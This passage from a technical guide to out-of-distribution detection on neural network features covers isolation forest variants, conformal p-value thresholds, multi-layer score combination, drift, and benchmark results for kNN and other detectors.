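A forest of 100 trees with a depth limit of 8 has at most 25,500 cuts. Each cut takes four bytes for the coordinate and four for the cut value, so the forest takes up about 200 kilobytes, compared with about 100 megabytes for the stored CIFAR-10 features of a kNN detector. Scoring an input takes at most 800 comparisons, however large the reference set is. Liu and colleagues emphasize these low memory and computing needs, and report that the forest compared favorably with LOF and a fast distance-based method, especially on large datasets.

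Small subsamples also protect against masking, which occurs when the reference set contains so many anomalies that they form a dense cluster and become hard to isolate. If 1% of 50,000 reference inputs are near-identical anomalies, the full set has a cluster of 500, but a subsample of 256 contains only two or three of them on average. *On Detecting Clustered Anomalies Using SCiForest* (Liu, Ting and Zhou, 2010) introduces a variant designed for anomalies that cluster together.

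A small subsample of network features can leave out much of what is normal. A random 256 images from ImageNet cover about 226 of its 1,000 classes, so each tree has no examples of the other 774. Normal inputs from those classes follow cuts that the tree made around other classes. The problem is much milder for CIFAR-10, where each tree has about 26 images per class. Subsamples of a few thousand are worth trying for a reference set with many clusters, although they make masking more likely.

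### Why learned features strain the method

The method assumes that anomalies are few and different from other points. Because each cut uses one coordinate, they have to differ on individual coordinates. This suits card payments, where the amount or the country may be unusual, but neural networks don't necessarily represent each property with its own coordinate.

Suppose normal features consist of 512 independent coordinates, each with a standard deviation of 1, and an anomaly is shifted by a distance of 10. If the shift is spread evenly over all the coordinates, each one moves by only 10/√512 ≈ 0.44, and about a third of normal inputs have a higher value on any given coordinate. A detector that measured the right combination of coordinates would place the anomaly 10 standard deviations from the mean, but each split in an isolation forest uses only one coordinate.

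If the whole shift falls on one coordinate, the forest can detect it only by cutting on that coordinate. An input passes at most 800 cuts in the 100 trees. With 512 features, that is at most 1.6 cuts per coordinate on average. With the 4,096 features of a typical language model layer, the average is at most 0.2, and there is at least an 82% chance that no cut on the input's path uses the shifted coordinate.

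Even when a tree picks the right coordinate, the cut does little to isolate the anomaly. The cut has to fall within the range of the reference values, which is roughly −2.8 to 2.8 for 256 Gaussian values, so it cannot fall in the empty space between 2.8 and 10. The anomaly goes to the upper side with half of the reference vectors on average, whereas a typical normal input stays with about 80% of them. That might shorten the anomaly's path by about one cut in one tree out of 100, which changes the mean path length by 0.01.

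If the anomaly were in the subsample, the range would extend to 10, and 56% of cuts on that coordinate would isolate it immediately. Even so, it is better to keep anomalies out of the reference set. In *Deep Isolation Forest for Anomaly Detection*, Xu, Pang and colleagues (2022) raised the share of anomalies in the training data from 0% to 10% on several databases, and detectors of all kinds generally got worse.

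Liu and colleagues do report good results on high-dimensional problems with many irrelevant attributes. Irrelevant attributes add useless cuts, but averaging over many trees can partly cancel their effect if some other attributes separate the anomalies on their own. Learned features may not meet that condition. Another remedy is to keep only the coordinates with high kurtosis, a measure of how heavy a distribution's tails are. This makes sense when the data contain anomalies, because the anomalies contribute to the tails. On a clean reference set, it selects coordinates on which normal inputs occasionally take extreme values, and those may not be the coordinates that reveal an anomaly.

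### Coordinates that never vary

A cut on a coordinate must lie between that coordinate's smallest and largest reference values. If a coordinate is zero for every reference input, no tree can cut it, so its value in a new input has no effect on the score.

For example, if all five reference points had a third coordinate of zero, an input at (0.966, 0.259, 5) would follow the same path as A in every possible tree and get A's low score of 0.475. Its distance to the nearest reference point would be about 5, so kNN distance would flag it.

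Many network units, especially those with ReLU activations, are inactive on most inputs. If a unit is zero on the whole reference set, the forest cannot split on it and so ignores its activity on an anomaly, even though that activity may be the clearest sign that something is wrong. Most trees also ignore rarely active units. A unit that is active on one reference input in a thousand is active in only 23% of subsamples of 256, and trees built on the other subsamples cannot split on it.

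Scaling feature vectors to length one helps a little, because a large value in one coordinate then shrinks all the others. The input in the example becomes (0.189, 0.051, 0.981). Its x value is now below 0.5, so both trees send it to the side with reference points 4 and 5, where its path length is 2, the same as B's. The effect is usually much weaker in a real layer. If the other features have a combined length of 20, a silent unit that rises to 5 shrinks them by only 3%.

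A direct solution is to list the coordinates that are constant on the reference set and raise a separate alarm when any of them changes by more than numerical noise. PCA does not help because it also drops directions with no variance.

### Artefact regions and oblique cuts

Cutting parallel to the axes also creates regions with misleadingly low scores. Other researchers had called these "ghost regions" before Xu and colleagues illustrated them with three artificial datasets. In the simplest, the normal data form one round cloud, so points at the same distance from its center should get about the same score, but the forest gives lower scores to points directly above, below, left or right of the cloud.

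With the cloud centered on the origin, test points at (4, 0) and (2.83, 2.83) are both 4 units from the center. The second point is extreme on both coordinates, so every cut tends to send it towards the edge of the data. The first is extreme only on x, and cuts on y group it with points from the middle of the cloud, so it has a longer path and a lower score than the second.

When the data form two clouds on a diagonal, the artefacts appear at the other two corners, where a point has the x value of one cloud and the y value of the other. A network feature vector there would combine a value typical of one class with a value typical of another, which could be the kind of anomaly the detector's builder wants to catch.

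Extended isolation forest, which Hariri, Kind and Brunner proposed in 2018, replaces the axis-parallel cuts with oblique ones. At each step it draws a random direction k, whose entries follow the standard normal distribution, and a random point p within the range of the current group. An input x goes to one side if

(x − p) · k ≤ 0,

and to the other side if not. Each cut now uses a combination of all the coordinates. The maps that Xu and colleagues plotted show weaker artefacts than those of the original forest, but the scores still vary unevenly around the data.

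Oblique cuts can also use a silent unit. On a constant coordinate, p has the constant value, so a new input that differs there adds its difference times a random weight to the sum. If the difference is large enough, it alone determines the input's side, and the input is effectively equally likely to go to either side. Suppose a cut divides 100 reference vectors into groups of 90 and 10. A normal input is usually in the larger group, so its group has 82 vectors on average. For an input equally likely to go to either side, the average is 50. Over several cuts, these smaller groups shorten the input's path.

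The required difference grows with the number of features. With 512 features of standard deviation 1, the sum for normal inputs has a standard deviation of about √512 ≈ 22.6. A silent unit that rises to 50 shifts the sum by about two standard deviations, but one that rises to 5 shifts it by only 0.2. Mixing coordinates dilutes an anomaly that stands out on a single one, so neither kind of cut is better for every anomaly. *Isolation-Based Outlier Detection* (Cortes, 2024) documents a software package that includes both kinds of cut and SCiForest, which makes it easy to compare them on the same features.

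### Random networks before the cuts

Oblique cuts are still straight, so if anomalies lie in the middle of a ring of normal points, no single cut can separate them from the ring. Xu and colleagues' Deep Isolation Forest therefore passes the data through neural networks with random, untrained weights and makes axis-parallel cuts on the outputs. These can correspond to curved cuts in the original space. Anomalies will happen to be easy to isolate in some of the outputs, which improves the average score over many trees.

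The standard version uses 50 random networks and grows six trees on the outputs of each, for a total of 300. To avoid storing 50 full sets of weights, it keeps one weight matrix W₀ per layer and gives network i the weights

Wᵢ = W₀ ∘ (pᵢqᵢᵀ),

where pᵢ and qᵢ are short random vectors and ∘ multiplies matrices entry by entry. If the network is a single linear layer, the cuts reduce to those of the older methods. The identity matrix gives the original isolation forest, and a single column of random weights gives oblique cuts.

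Deep Isolation Forest also changes the score. The original score depends only on which side of each cut an input falls, so a value just beyond the reference range counts the same as a value a hundred times larger. Xu and colleagues multiply this score by the average distance between the input's value and the cut at each step. If two inputs have the same original score, the one farther from the cuts on its path, on average, now scores higher.

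They compared the three forests on ten databases, running all the methods themselves. These are the AUROCs on five of the databases, with the averages:

| Data | Features | Original | Extended | Deep |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoor attacks on computer networks | 197 | 0.731 | 0.902 | 0.918 |
| News texts (R8) | 9,468 | 0.853 | 0.854 | 0.930 |
| Forest cover | 11 | 0.888 | 0.872 | 0.972 |
| Card fraud | 30 | 0.950 | 0.950 | 0.953 |
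| Molecules (Thrombin) | 139,352 | 0.905 | out of memory | 0.913 |
| Average of the nine sets that all three completed | | 0.829 | 0.888 | 0.926 |
| Average of all ten | | 0.836 | – | 0.925 |

The number of features does not predict where the original forest fails. It does well on the molecule data, which has by far the most features, but badly on the network attacks. Oblique cuts do much better than straight cuts on the network attacks, no better on the news texts, and slightly worse on forest cover.

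The tests closest to running a forest on network features use chemical compounds represented as graphs. Xu and colleagues gave the older forests features from a trained graph network, while Deep Isolation Forest used the same architecture with random weights. Deep Isolation Forest did best on three of the four sets, including p53, where it reached an AUROC of 0.680, against 0.619 for the original forest on trained features. On the fourth, PPAR, the original forest scored higher, with 0.733 against 0.701. Both the features and the forest changed, so the comparison doesn't isolate the contribution of either.

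*Unsupervised Learning for Detection of Rare Driving Scenarios* (Le, Manhardt and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to 100 hours of driving data. Of its 100 highest-scoring events, 84 matched a set of rules for hazardous driving, such as a large change of speed on a wet road. The original isolation forest matched 65. The evidence is limited because the rules used the same handmade features as the detectors and nobody had labeled the events independently. It is also unclear why 12 of 100 randomly chosen events matched the rules when the rules picked out only about 2% of the data.

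To monitor a particular model, a builder can put the random networks on top of its frozen features, but the scale of those features matters. Le and colleagues draw the weights from a standard normal distribution and use tanh, which flattens out for inputs beyond about 3 in either direction. With 512 features of typical size 1, the first layer's units receive inputs of magnitude around 22.6, so most of them output almost exactly 1 or −1. Shrinking the features first preserves more of the differences in magnitude.

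### A forest as a test of language model features

Hermary, Mejri and Aouada (2026), in *Evaluating Language Model Features for Zero-Shot Time-Series Anomaly Detection Under Isolation Assumption*, used an isolation forest to test whether a language model trained on text gives useful features for sensor readings, rather than to build the best detector. The data came from computer servers, a pump, a water treatment plant and a water distribution network.

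They turned the readings at each time step into one input vector, ran windows of 4 to 128 steps through the model, and joined the output vectors of each window into a single vector. PCA then reduced this vector to 512 dimensions, which kept about 98% of the variance on average. They scored the windows with a forest of 100 trees fitted to the test data, anomalies included, so the results do not show how well the forest would do with a clean reference set.

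One way to prepare the inputs was to pad each reading with zeros to match the language model's width. When Hermary and colleagues ran the forest directly on these padded vectors, without the language model, they got results identical to those from the raw data. The hundreds of added coordinates never varied, so they could not affect the scores.

For their main comparison, they stretched each reading to the required width by interpolation. They also repeated the test with language models whose weights were random. These are the AUROCs, averaged over all datasets and window lengths:

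| Features | Trained weights | Random weights |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.572 | 0.601 |
| Phi-3 | 0.564 | 0.597 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.594 | 0.601 |
| Qwen2 (0.5B) | 0.615 | 0.600 |

On the raw data, the forest's average was 0.376. All four models improved on that, but a value below 0.5 means that the forest ranked anomalies as more normal than normal data. Reversing the raw scores would give 0.624, higher than any entry in the table, although nobody could know to do this without labels. The raw result also depends heavily on window length. For the water treatment plant, it was 0.134 with windows of 4 steps and 0.638 with windows of 16.

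The ranking may be reversed because the data violate the assumption that anomalies are few. About 28% of the server readings are anomalous, and in the water treatment data an anomaly lasts 1,561 steps on average. Long stretches of similar readings can form dense clusters, which are hard to isolate when the forest is fitted to the same data. The language model features did not fix the ranking on every dataset, and on the water distribution network every model averaged below 0.5 with either kind of weights.

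Random weights did about as well as trained ones, so most of the gain cannot come from what the models learned from text. Hermary and colleagues attribute the gain to the architecture, because random language models also did better than a random linear projection or a small random network. Size did not help either, and with two of the three ways of preparing the inputs, a Qwen2 model with 7 billion parameters scored 7 to 8 points lower than the one with 0.5 billion. Anyone who tests a model's features with an isolation forest should therefore run the same test on an untrained copy before crediting a good score to training.

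## Setting the threshold and combining layers

The builder chooses a tolerable false-alarm rate and sets the threshold at the score that this fraction of normal inputs exceeds.

### A quantile of held-out scores

Let α be the share of normal inputs that may raise an alarm, for example 5%.

1. Hold out n normal inputs that played no part in training the network or fitting the detector.
2. Score them.
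3. Sort the scores from lowest to highest and take the one at position (1 − α)(n + 1), rounded up, as the threshold.
4. Flag every new input that scores above it.

With 999 held-out inputs and α = 5%, the threshold is the 950th score.

Skipping step 1 and scoring the reference set itself tends to give too low a threshold. The error is worst for kNN, because each reference point is its own nearest neighbor. In the running example with k = 1, all five reference points score zero, so the threshold is zero and the detector flags even A, which lies inside a cluster. With k = 50 the error is smaller, because counting the point itself only replaces the distance to the 50th neighbor with the distance to the 49th.

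Leaving each point out of its own list of neighbors removes this error but not a second one. The network trained on the reference inputs, so it may place them closer together than it places new ones. Rainey and colleagues set their 1% threshold on the reference set, evidently without counting each image as its own neighbor, and their detectors flagged 1.0% to 1.7% of new images made in the same way. (The new images showed the objects from a slightly steeper angle than the training images, which may explain part of the excess.)

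Other detectors have this problem to different degrees. It is severe for Mahalanobis distance when the reference set is small. Estimating the mean and covariance from 1,000 Gaussian vectors of 512 features gives those same vectors an average squared distance of about 512, compared with about 1,054 for new normal vectors. An isolation forest is hardly affected, because a tree grown on 256 of 50,000 vectors has only a 0.5% chance of containing any particular one.

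A random split can also fail if the data contain near-copies. If ten templates produced all the normal prompts, for example, every held-out prompt has near-copies in the reference set and scores low. Holding out whole templates, users or days avoids this. In each of these cases, the alarm rate is above α from the first day of use, although the threshold looked right on the data used to set it.

### The conformal p-value

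The same held-out scores can turn any anomaly score into a number with a fixed meaning, the conformal p-value:

p(x) = (1 + number of held-out scores at least as high as the score of x) / (n + 1).

If 49 of 999 held-out inputs score at least as high as x, then p(x) = 50/1,000 = 0.05. The rule p(x) ≤ α flags the same inputs as the quantile threshold, apart from ties.

For any threshold t, the probability that a new normal input has p(x) ≤ t is at most t. The new score is equally likely to take any rank among the n + 1 scores, so with 1,000 scores it has a 5% chance of being in the top 50. This requires the scores to be exchangeable, meaning that every ordering is equally likely, as when all the inputs come independently from one source. The guarantee covers only false alarms, so even a detector that assigns random scores satisfies it. A p-value of 0.01 also does not mean that the input has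 a 1% chance of being normal.

The smallest possible p-value with n held-out inputs is 1/(n + 1), so an alarm rate of 0.1% requires n to be at least 999. With 99 held-out inputs, no p-value can fall below 0.01, and a detector set to flag inputs at 0.001 will never raise an alarm, which is easy to mistake for a lack of anomalies.

Even 999 held-out inputs are barely enough to set a threshold for a 0.1% false alarm rate. In *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021) stress that the guarantee is an average over the held-out sets a builder might have drawn. For a particular set of n inputs and a target rate α, the real false alarm rate follows a Beta(ℓ, n + 1 − ℓ) distribution, where ℓ is (n + 1)α rounded down. With n = 999 and α = 0.1%, there is a 14% chance that the real rate is more than twice the target. With n = 9,999, that chance drops to 0.5%. The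 relative spread is roughly 1/√(nα), so keeping it to 10% takes about 100/α held-out inputs, or 100,000 for a rate of 0.1%.

A builder who needs more assurance can adjust the p-values upward so that they hold for, say, 90% of possible held-out sets. In an example by Bates and colleagues with 1,000 held-out inputs, a p-value of 0.025 becomes about 0.038. The smallest possible p-value becomes 0.0046, so an alarm rate of 0.1% is no longer possible.

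A single threshold also controls the false alarm rate only across all normal inputs together, so one varied class can produce most of the false alarms. *A statistical framework for efficient out of distribution detection* (Haroush, Frostig and colleagues, 2021) instead computes a separate p-value against each class and flags an input only if the largest is at most α. Testing only the class that the network predicts takes less compute but weakens the guarantee, because misclassified normal inputs may also raise alarms. For a classifier with 90% accuracy and α = 5%, the bound on false alarms rises to 0.05 × 0.9 + 0.1, or 14.5%. Separate p-values also require more data, because each class needs its own held-out inputs. With α = 0.1% and a thousand classes, the builder would have to hold out 999,000 inputs.

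### Why most alarms can be false

Suppose 100,000 inputs arrive, 100 of them anomalous, and the detector performs as kNN distance did on the contrastive ImageNet network of Sun and colleagues. That method's average FPR95 was 38.5%, so it caught 61.5% of anomalies when it flagged 5% of normal inputs.

| | Inputs | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Anomalous | 100 | about 62 |
| Normal | 99,900 | 4,995 |

Only about 1.2% of the alarms are correct. In a test with equal numbers of normal and anomalous inputs, 92% of the same detector's alarms would be correct, so a detector can do well on a benchmark and still disappoint in deployment. Reviewers see the problem when they open dozens of alarms in a row without finding an anomaly.

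For half of the alarms to be correct at the same catch rate, the detector could flag only about 0.06% of normal inputs. Raising the threshold that far would also lower the catch rate, and FPR95 doesn't measure by how much. The builder should therefore measure the catch rate at the alarm rate that reviewers can handle.

For inputs processed in batches, the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure can directly control the share of alarms that are false. It sorts the m p-values from smallest to largest, finds the largest j for which the j-th p-value is at most jq/m, and flags the inputs with the j smallest p-values. Bates and colleagues prove that with conformal p-values the expected share of alarms that are false stays at or below q, again on average over held-out sets. The procedure needs very small p-values when anomalies are rare. With m = 100,000 and q = 10%, flagging 100 inputs requires p-values of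 0.0001 or less, and so at least 9,999 held-out inputs. With only 999 held-out inputs, the procedure either flags at least 1,000 inputs or flags none.

### Combining scores from several layers

The best layer varies with the anomaly, so scoring several may help, and the gain can be large. Haroush and colleagues tested their multi-layer detector on image classifiers, using images from other datasets as anomalies. It detected 96.4% of them on average while flagging 5% of normal images, but at most 64.7% when restricted to a single layer near the output. Most of these anomalies were far-OOD, where early layers help. For OOD images closer to the training data, giving the final layer more weight improved the results.

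Raw scores from different layers are not comparable. If distances run from 0.1 to 0.3 at one layer and from 20 to 60 at another, their mean depends almost entirely on the second layer, and the combined detector raises nearly the same alarms as that layer alone. *Enhancing Out-of-Distribution Detection with Multitesting-based Layer-wise Feature Fusion* (2024) avoids this by converting each layer's score to a p-value before combining them. Subtracting the held-out mean and dividing by the standard deviation also works, and it preserves the size of extreme scores, whereas every score above the held-out maximum gets the same p-value.

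The builder then needs a rule for combining the results from the m layers. Taking the maximum anomaly score corresponds to taking the smallest p-value. The table applies four rules to two inputs, each scored at ten layers. The first input is slightly unusual at every layer (p = 0.1). The second is very unusual at one layer (p = 0.001) and has p = 0.5 at the other nine.

| Rule | Combined p-value | Slightly unusual everywhere | Very unusual at one layer |
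|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 2 × the mean | 0.20 | 0.90 |
| Smallest | m × the smallest | 1.00 | 0.01 |
| Simes | smallest value of m × (i-th smallest p) / i | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| Fisher | chance that −2 Σ ln p would be this large for independent layers | 0.0008 | 0.16 |

Fisher's method accumulates weak evidence, while the smallest p-value and Simes respond to one strong signal. Haroush and colleagues got their best results using Simes across the channels within a layer and Fisher across layers. To them, this suggests that signs of abnormality tend to spread across the network's layers.

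Fisher's result of 0.0008 is correct only if the layers are independent, but each layer computes its features from earlier ones. In the extreme case where all ten layers give the same p-value, ten values of 0.1 are no stronger evidence than one. A Fisher test set to flag 5% of normal inputs would then flag 21%. *A General Framework For Detecting Anomalous Inputs to DNN Classifiers* (2020) acknowledges this weakness and offers the harmonic mean of the p-values as an alternative for dependent tests. For kNN scores, *p-DkNN* (2022) doubles the arithmetic mean of the p-values. This rule suits strong dependence but is conservative, as the table shows.

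A simpler solution is to treat the combined value as a new anomaly score. The builder runs the held-out normal inputs through the whole calculation and uses a quantile of the results as the threshold, as with a single layer. Haroush and colleagues do this for their final p-value, which restores the intended false alarm rate however the layers depend on each other. If the builder skips this step, the combined detector exceeds its intended false alarm rate even though each layer on its own keeps to it.

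Recalibration doesn't recover detection power lost by combining layers. Suppose an anomaly raises one layer's score by 4 standard deviations and leaves 15 independent layers unchanged. The mean of the 16 scores rises by 0.25 and has a standard deviation of 0.25, so the anomaly raises it by only 1 standard deviation. If the layers were strongly correlated, the mean would fluctuate more and the signal would be even weaker. *Multiple Testing Framework for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022) warns that a sum can also miss some anomalies entirely, for instance when one layer's score rises by 3 and another's falls by 3. Both problems show up as anomalies that one layer catches and the combined score misses.

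Combining layers can also reinforce a wrong ranking. In Johnston and colleagues' tests on language models, it raised the AUROC of LOF on addition problems from a single-layer average of 0.855 to 0.999 for one model. For another model, it lowered the AUROC of Mahalanobis distance on science questions from a single-layer average of 0.419 to 0.365. Nearly all the easy science questions used to fit the detector had the answer "true" and nearly all the test questions had the answer "false", so the layers probably shared an error that had little to do with the anomaly.

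### When the normal population drifts

A threshold is only valid while new normal inputs resemble the held-out ones. Suppose the scores of normal inputs follow a standard normal distribution and then rise by half a standard deviation, perhaps because users begin to write longer prompts. A threshold set for 5% false alarms now gives 12.6%, and one set for 0.1% gives 0.48%, so the relative increase is larger for stricter thresholds.

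Real shifts can be much larger. Rainey and colleagues chose the noise in their simulated radar images to match real ones. Their detectors, set to flag 1%, flagged between 9% and 33% of real images taken from similar angles, even though the classifiers labeled 69% to 87% of these images correctly. In use, a shift like this causes a sudden rise in alarms.

Scores can also drift downward, for instance if traffic becomes more uniform. The detector then raises fewer alarms and misses more anomalies, and this problem is likely to go unreported.

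Drift in either direction shows up in the p-values of ordinary traffic. If anomalies are rare, about half of all inputs should have a p-value below 0.5. After the shift of half a standard deviation, 69% would. The p-values in a batch all depend on the same held-out set, so a formal test that treats them as independent can raise too many false alarms. Bates and colleagues show that if the batch is three times as large as the held-out set, Fisher's method with a nominal error rate of 5% raises a false alarm about 20% of the time.

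The usual remedy is to recompute the threshold from recent normal data. *ConfHit* (2026), a method for screening generated designs, points to extensions of conformal p-values for inputs whose distribution has changed. These extensions give more weight to the kinds of held-out inputs that have become more common, so they cannot help with kinds missing from the held-out set.

Recent data may also contain the anomalies that the detector should catch. If 0.5% of the data are anomalies that score above every normal input, a new threshold set to flag 0.1% will miss four fifths of these anomalies. The alarm rate will stay on target and won't reveal the misses, so the builder has to check whether the threshold rises with each update and inspect the highest-scoring inputs before accepting them as normal.

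## How the detectors have done on benchmarks

Of the detectors described so far, kNN distance has performed best on network features. Its lead is large on far-OOD images but small or absent on near-OOD ones, and is partly due to weak settings for the other detectors.

### Seven detectors on the same features

The most direct comparison comes from Sun and colleagues, who gave identical features to seven detectors. They took the features from a ResNet-18 that they had trained on CIFAR-10 with a contrastive loss. The anomalies came from five other image collections, which show house numbers, textures and various scenes, so all of them were far-OOD. These are the averages over the five collections:

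| Detector | Settings | FPR95 | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| kNN distance | k = 50 | 11.1% | 0.979 |
| Mahalanobis distance | one Gaussian per class | 16.5% | 0.972 |
| PCA | 50 components | 37.3% | 0.831 |
| LOF | k = 50 | 40.1% | 0.935 |
| One-class SVM | Gaussian kernel, γ = 1/512, ν = 0.5 | 52.3% | 0.652 |
| Isolation forest | 100 trees, 256 vectors each | 65.5% | 0.770 |
| LODA | 10 histogram bins | 76.4% | 0.626 |

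PCA, used here as a detector, gives high scores to inputs that lie far out along directions in which the reference features hardly vary. LODA combines many weak histogram-based detectors.

The one-class SVM has a better FPR95 than the isolation forest but a worse AUROC. At a threshold that accepts 95% of normal images, the SVM catches 48% of the anomalies and the forest 35%. Each anomaly caught scores higher than at least 95% of normal images, so the SVM's AUROC of 0.652 implies that the anomalies it misses score higher than only 33% to 38% of normal images on average. The SVM therefore tends to rank the missed anomalies, about half of the total, as more normal than a typical CIFAR-10 photograph. The anomalies that the forest misses score higher than about two thirds of normal images on average, so lowering the threshold would help the forest more than the SVM.

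The SVM's settings probably explain much of its poor result. The parameter γ equals 1/(2σ²), where σ is the kernel width, so γ = 1/512 means σ = 16. If the features had length one, as they did for kNN, no two were more than 2 apart, so every similarity was between 0.992 and 1. As with the widest kernel in the running example, the detector then ranks inputs by their distance to a single center, so an anomaly between several of the ten CIFAR-10 classes can look normal.

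Sun and colleagues ran all these detectors themselves. They chose k for their own method from ten candidates but list only one setting for each rival. The SVM's γ and ν are common software defaults, so its score is weak evidence against a one-class SVM with a well-chosen kernel width. The forest also uses the usual settings, but its low score fits a known weakness, which is that each cut uses only one of the 512 features. A builder therefore has more reason to retune the SVM than the forest.

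Mahalanobis distance came closest to kNN, and which of the two does better depends on the anomalies. On the features of an ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier, kNN had a lower average FPR95 (29%) than Mahalanobis distance (38%). But Mahalanobis distance did better on three of the five collections of anomalies, including house numbers, where it wrongly accepted 9% of the images and kNN accepted 28%. Its average was higher because it accepted 68% and 84% of the images in two collections of scenes.

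The five collections are also fairly easy. On the contrastive features, kNN had an FPR95 of 22% to 39% on four harder test sets, of which CIFAR-100 was the hardest. It still did better than Mahalanobis distance, which had an FPR95 of 30% to 46% on the same sets.

### The ImageNet figures

For ImageNet, Sun and colleagues took anomalies from iNaturalist (photographs of living species), SUN and Places (scenes), and Textures, using only categories that ImageNet lacks. For comparison, the table includes ODIN, by Liang and colleagues, and the energy score, which both use the network's output rather than its features. The first four rows use the same ordinary ResNet-50 classifier, and the last row uses a contrastively trained one. All columns except the last give FPR95.

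| Detector | iNaturalist | SUN | Places | Textures | Average | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| kNN distance | 59.8% | 68.9% | 78.2% | 10.9% | 54.7% | 0.844 |
| ODIN | 47.7% | 60.2% | 67.9% | 50.2% | 56.5% | 0.854 |
| Energy score | 55.7% | 59.3% | 64.9% | 53.7% | 58.4% | 0.862 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 97.0% | 98.5% | 98.4% | 55.8% | 87.4% | 0.555 |
| kNN, contrastive network | 30.2% | 49.0% | 59.2% | 15.6% | 38.5% | 0.909 |

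With the ordinary classifier, kNN wrongly accepts 11% of images from Textures and 78% of images from Places. Its average FPR95 is the lowest of the four detectors only because of Textures. On the other three datasets it averages 69%, compared with 59% for ODIN and 60% for the energy score. Its average AUROC is lower than theirs even with Textures included. On this network, someone who expects unfamiliar scenes would do better with either of these output-based scores.

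Sun and colleagues report that kNN beats the best baseline by 18 points. They compare kNN on the contrastive network (38.5%) with ODIN on the ordinary one (56.5%), so most of the gain comes from the change in training. On the ordinary network, the gain is 1.8 points.

The network also affects which anomalies are easy to detect. On a vision transformer, a network that processes an image as a sequence of patches, kNN had an FPR95 of 7% on iNaturalist and 40% on Textures, whereas on the ResNet-50 it did better on Textures than on iNaturalist. With the vision transformer, kNN's average FPR95 over the four collections was 38%, compared with 63% for Mahalanobis distance.

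### OpenOOD in 2022 and after

The *OpenOOD* suite runs every method on the same networks and test sets and tunes them all by the same rule, which leaves less room for authors to favor their own detector. Its results aren't fully independent evidence about kNN, because Yiyou Sun and Yixuan Li worked on the kNN paper and on both editions of the suite.

In both editions, each method uses the settings that give the highest AUROC on validation data that include real OOD images. The 2022 edition allowed five common values to be tried for each method. For version 1.5, Zhang and colleagues also required that the validation anomalies share no classes with the test anomalies. Even so, the detectors benefit from example anomalies, which someone building a detector may not have. For ImageNet, the validation anomalies come from OpenImage-O, which also supplies some of the far-OOD test images.

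The next table compares kNN's AUROC in version 1.5 with the best score among the other post-hoc methods, which work on a trained classifier without retraining it.

| Normal data | kNN, near-OOD | Best other, near-OOD | kNN, far-OOD | Best other, far-OOD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.906 | 0.898 | 0.930 | 0.935 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.802 | 0.811 | 0.824 | 0.829 |
| ImageNet-200 | 0.816 | 0.837 | 0.932 | 0.939 |
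| ImageNet-1K | 0.711 | 0.782 | 0.902 | 0.957 |

On near-OOD data, kNN ranks first of 20 post-hoc methods for CIFAR-10, ninth for ImageNet-200 (a subset with 200 classes) and fifteenth of 19 for ImageNet-1K. On far-OOD data, it ranks second for both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet-200 and seventh for ImageNet-1K. The simplest baseline, which uses only the highest class probability in the network's output, scores 0.760 on near-OOD data for ImageNet-1K, five points more than kNN.

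No other method is best on every benchmark either. ASH, which removes or adjusts some of the network's activations before computing the output, leads on ImageNet-1K with a near-OOD AUROC of 0.782 and a far-OOD AUROC of 0.957, but its near-OOD AUROC on CIFAR-10 is only 0.753. Someone choosing a detector from the ImageNet results alone would pick one that does badly on a small classifier.

kNN looked better on ImageNet in 2022, when its AUROCs were 0.808 and 0.980 and its near-OOD score was the highest of the post-hoc methods. The main change since then was in the test sets. The 2022 near-OOD group included iNaturalist and OpenImage-O, which version 1.5 counts as far-OOD. The new near-OOD group consists of NINCO, a set of 5,879 hand-checked images, and SSB-hard, which has 49,000 images from 980 categories. The old far-OOD group included handwritten digits and house numbers, which are much easier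 to tell from ImageNet photographs.

*COMBOOD* (2026) describes kNN as the best post-hoc method in OpenOOD on both near-OOD and far-OOD data, and proposes a detector that beats kNN in most of the paper's tests on both. That description is close to the 2022 averages, where kNN came first on near-OOD data and second on far-OOD data. But it is wrong for ImageNet-1K in version 1.5, where a detector can beat kNN without being one of the best.

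On CIFAR-10, where the near-OOD sets barely changed, kNN's near-OOD score was almost the same in both editions, at 0.905 and 0.906, while the score for Mahalanobis distance rose from 0.665 to 0.842. The 2022 edition ran each method only once, but chance probably doesn't explain the rise, since the standard deviation across three training runs for version 1.5 was only 0.024. A change in the implementation or settings is more likely. Older scores for Mahalanobis distance therefore warrant more caution than those for kNN.

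Results in version 1.5 also qualify the claim that contrastive training improves nearest-neighbor detection. This version includes CIDER, which trains a network contrastively and compares new inputs with stored training features. Compared with kNN on an ordinary network, CIDER raised the far-OOD AUROC for ImageNet-1K from 0.902 to 0.922 but lowered the near-OOD AUROC from 0.711 to 0.690. For CIFAR-100, it lowered the near-OOD AUROC from 0.802 to 0.731. CIDER uses a different contrastive loss from Sun and colleagues, so this is not a repeat of their experiment. But their ImageNet tests included nothing like the new near-OOD group, so a builder who expects near-OOD inputs should test a contrastive network before relying on it.

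In the standard tests, every normal image looks much like the training data. Zhang and colleagues also ran a full-spectrum test, which adds corrupted, restyled and newly collected photographs of known classes to the normal images. A detector must then accept a drawing of a familiar animal and still reject a photograph of an unfamiliar one. For most detectors, near-OOD AUROC on ImageNet-1K fell by more than 10 points. MOS, which trains the network on a two-level hierarchy of classes, had the smallest drop, from 0.729 to 0.662. The standard scores are likely to be too optimistic when appearance changes, so builders who expect such changes would benefit from including them in their own tests.

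Measured speeds also differ between benchmarks. In Sun and colleagues' tests, searching the full ImageNet reference set added only 3.3 to 3.4 milliseconds per image. Zhang and colleagues, who timed batches of 200 images, list kNN among the methods that can make inference orders of magnitude slower. The network takes less time per image when images are batched, so the search may account for a larger share of the total. Their search software may also have been slower.

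### Deep SVDD and nearest neighbors

The 2022 edition of *OpenOOD* includes Deep SVDD, but neither edition includes a one-class SVM or an isolation forest. Besides the OOD tests, the 2022 edition has tests that split one dataset by class, so that the network trains on some classes and the rest serve as anomalies. These are the AUROCs:

| Normal data | Anomalies | kNN | Deep SVDD |
|---|---|---|---|
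| Six MNIST digits | The other four | 0.975 | 0.558 |
| Six CIFAR-10 classes | The other four | 0.869 | 0.484 |
| 50 CIFAR-100 classes | The other 50 | 0.834 | 0.464 |
| 20 Tiny ImageNet classes | The other 180 | 0.741 | 0.527 |
| All of CIFAR-10 | Near-OOD | 0.905 | 0.564 |
| All of CIFAR-10 | Far-OOD | 0.928 | 0.589 |
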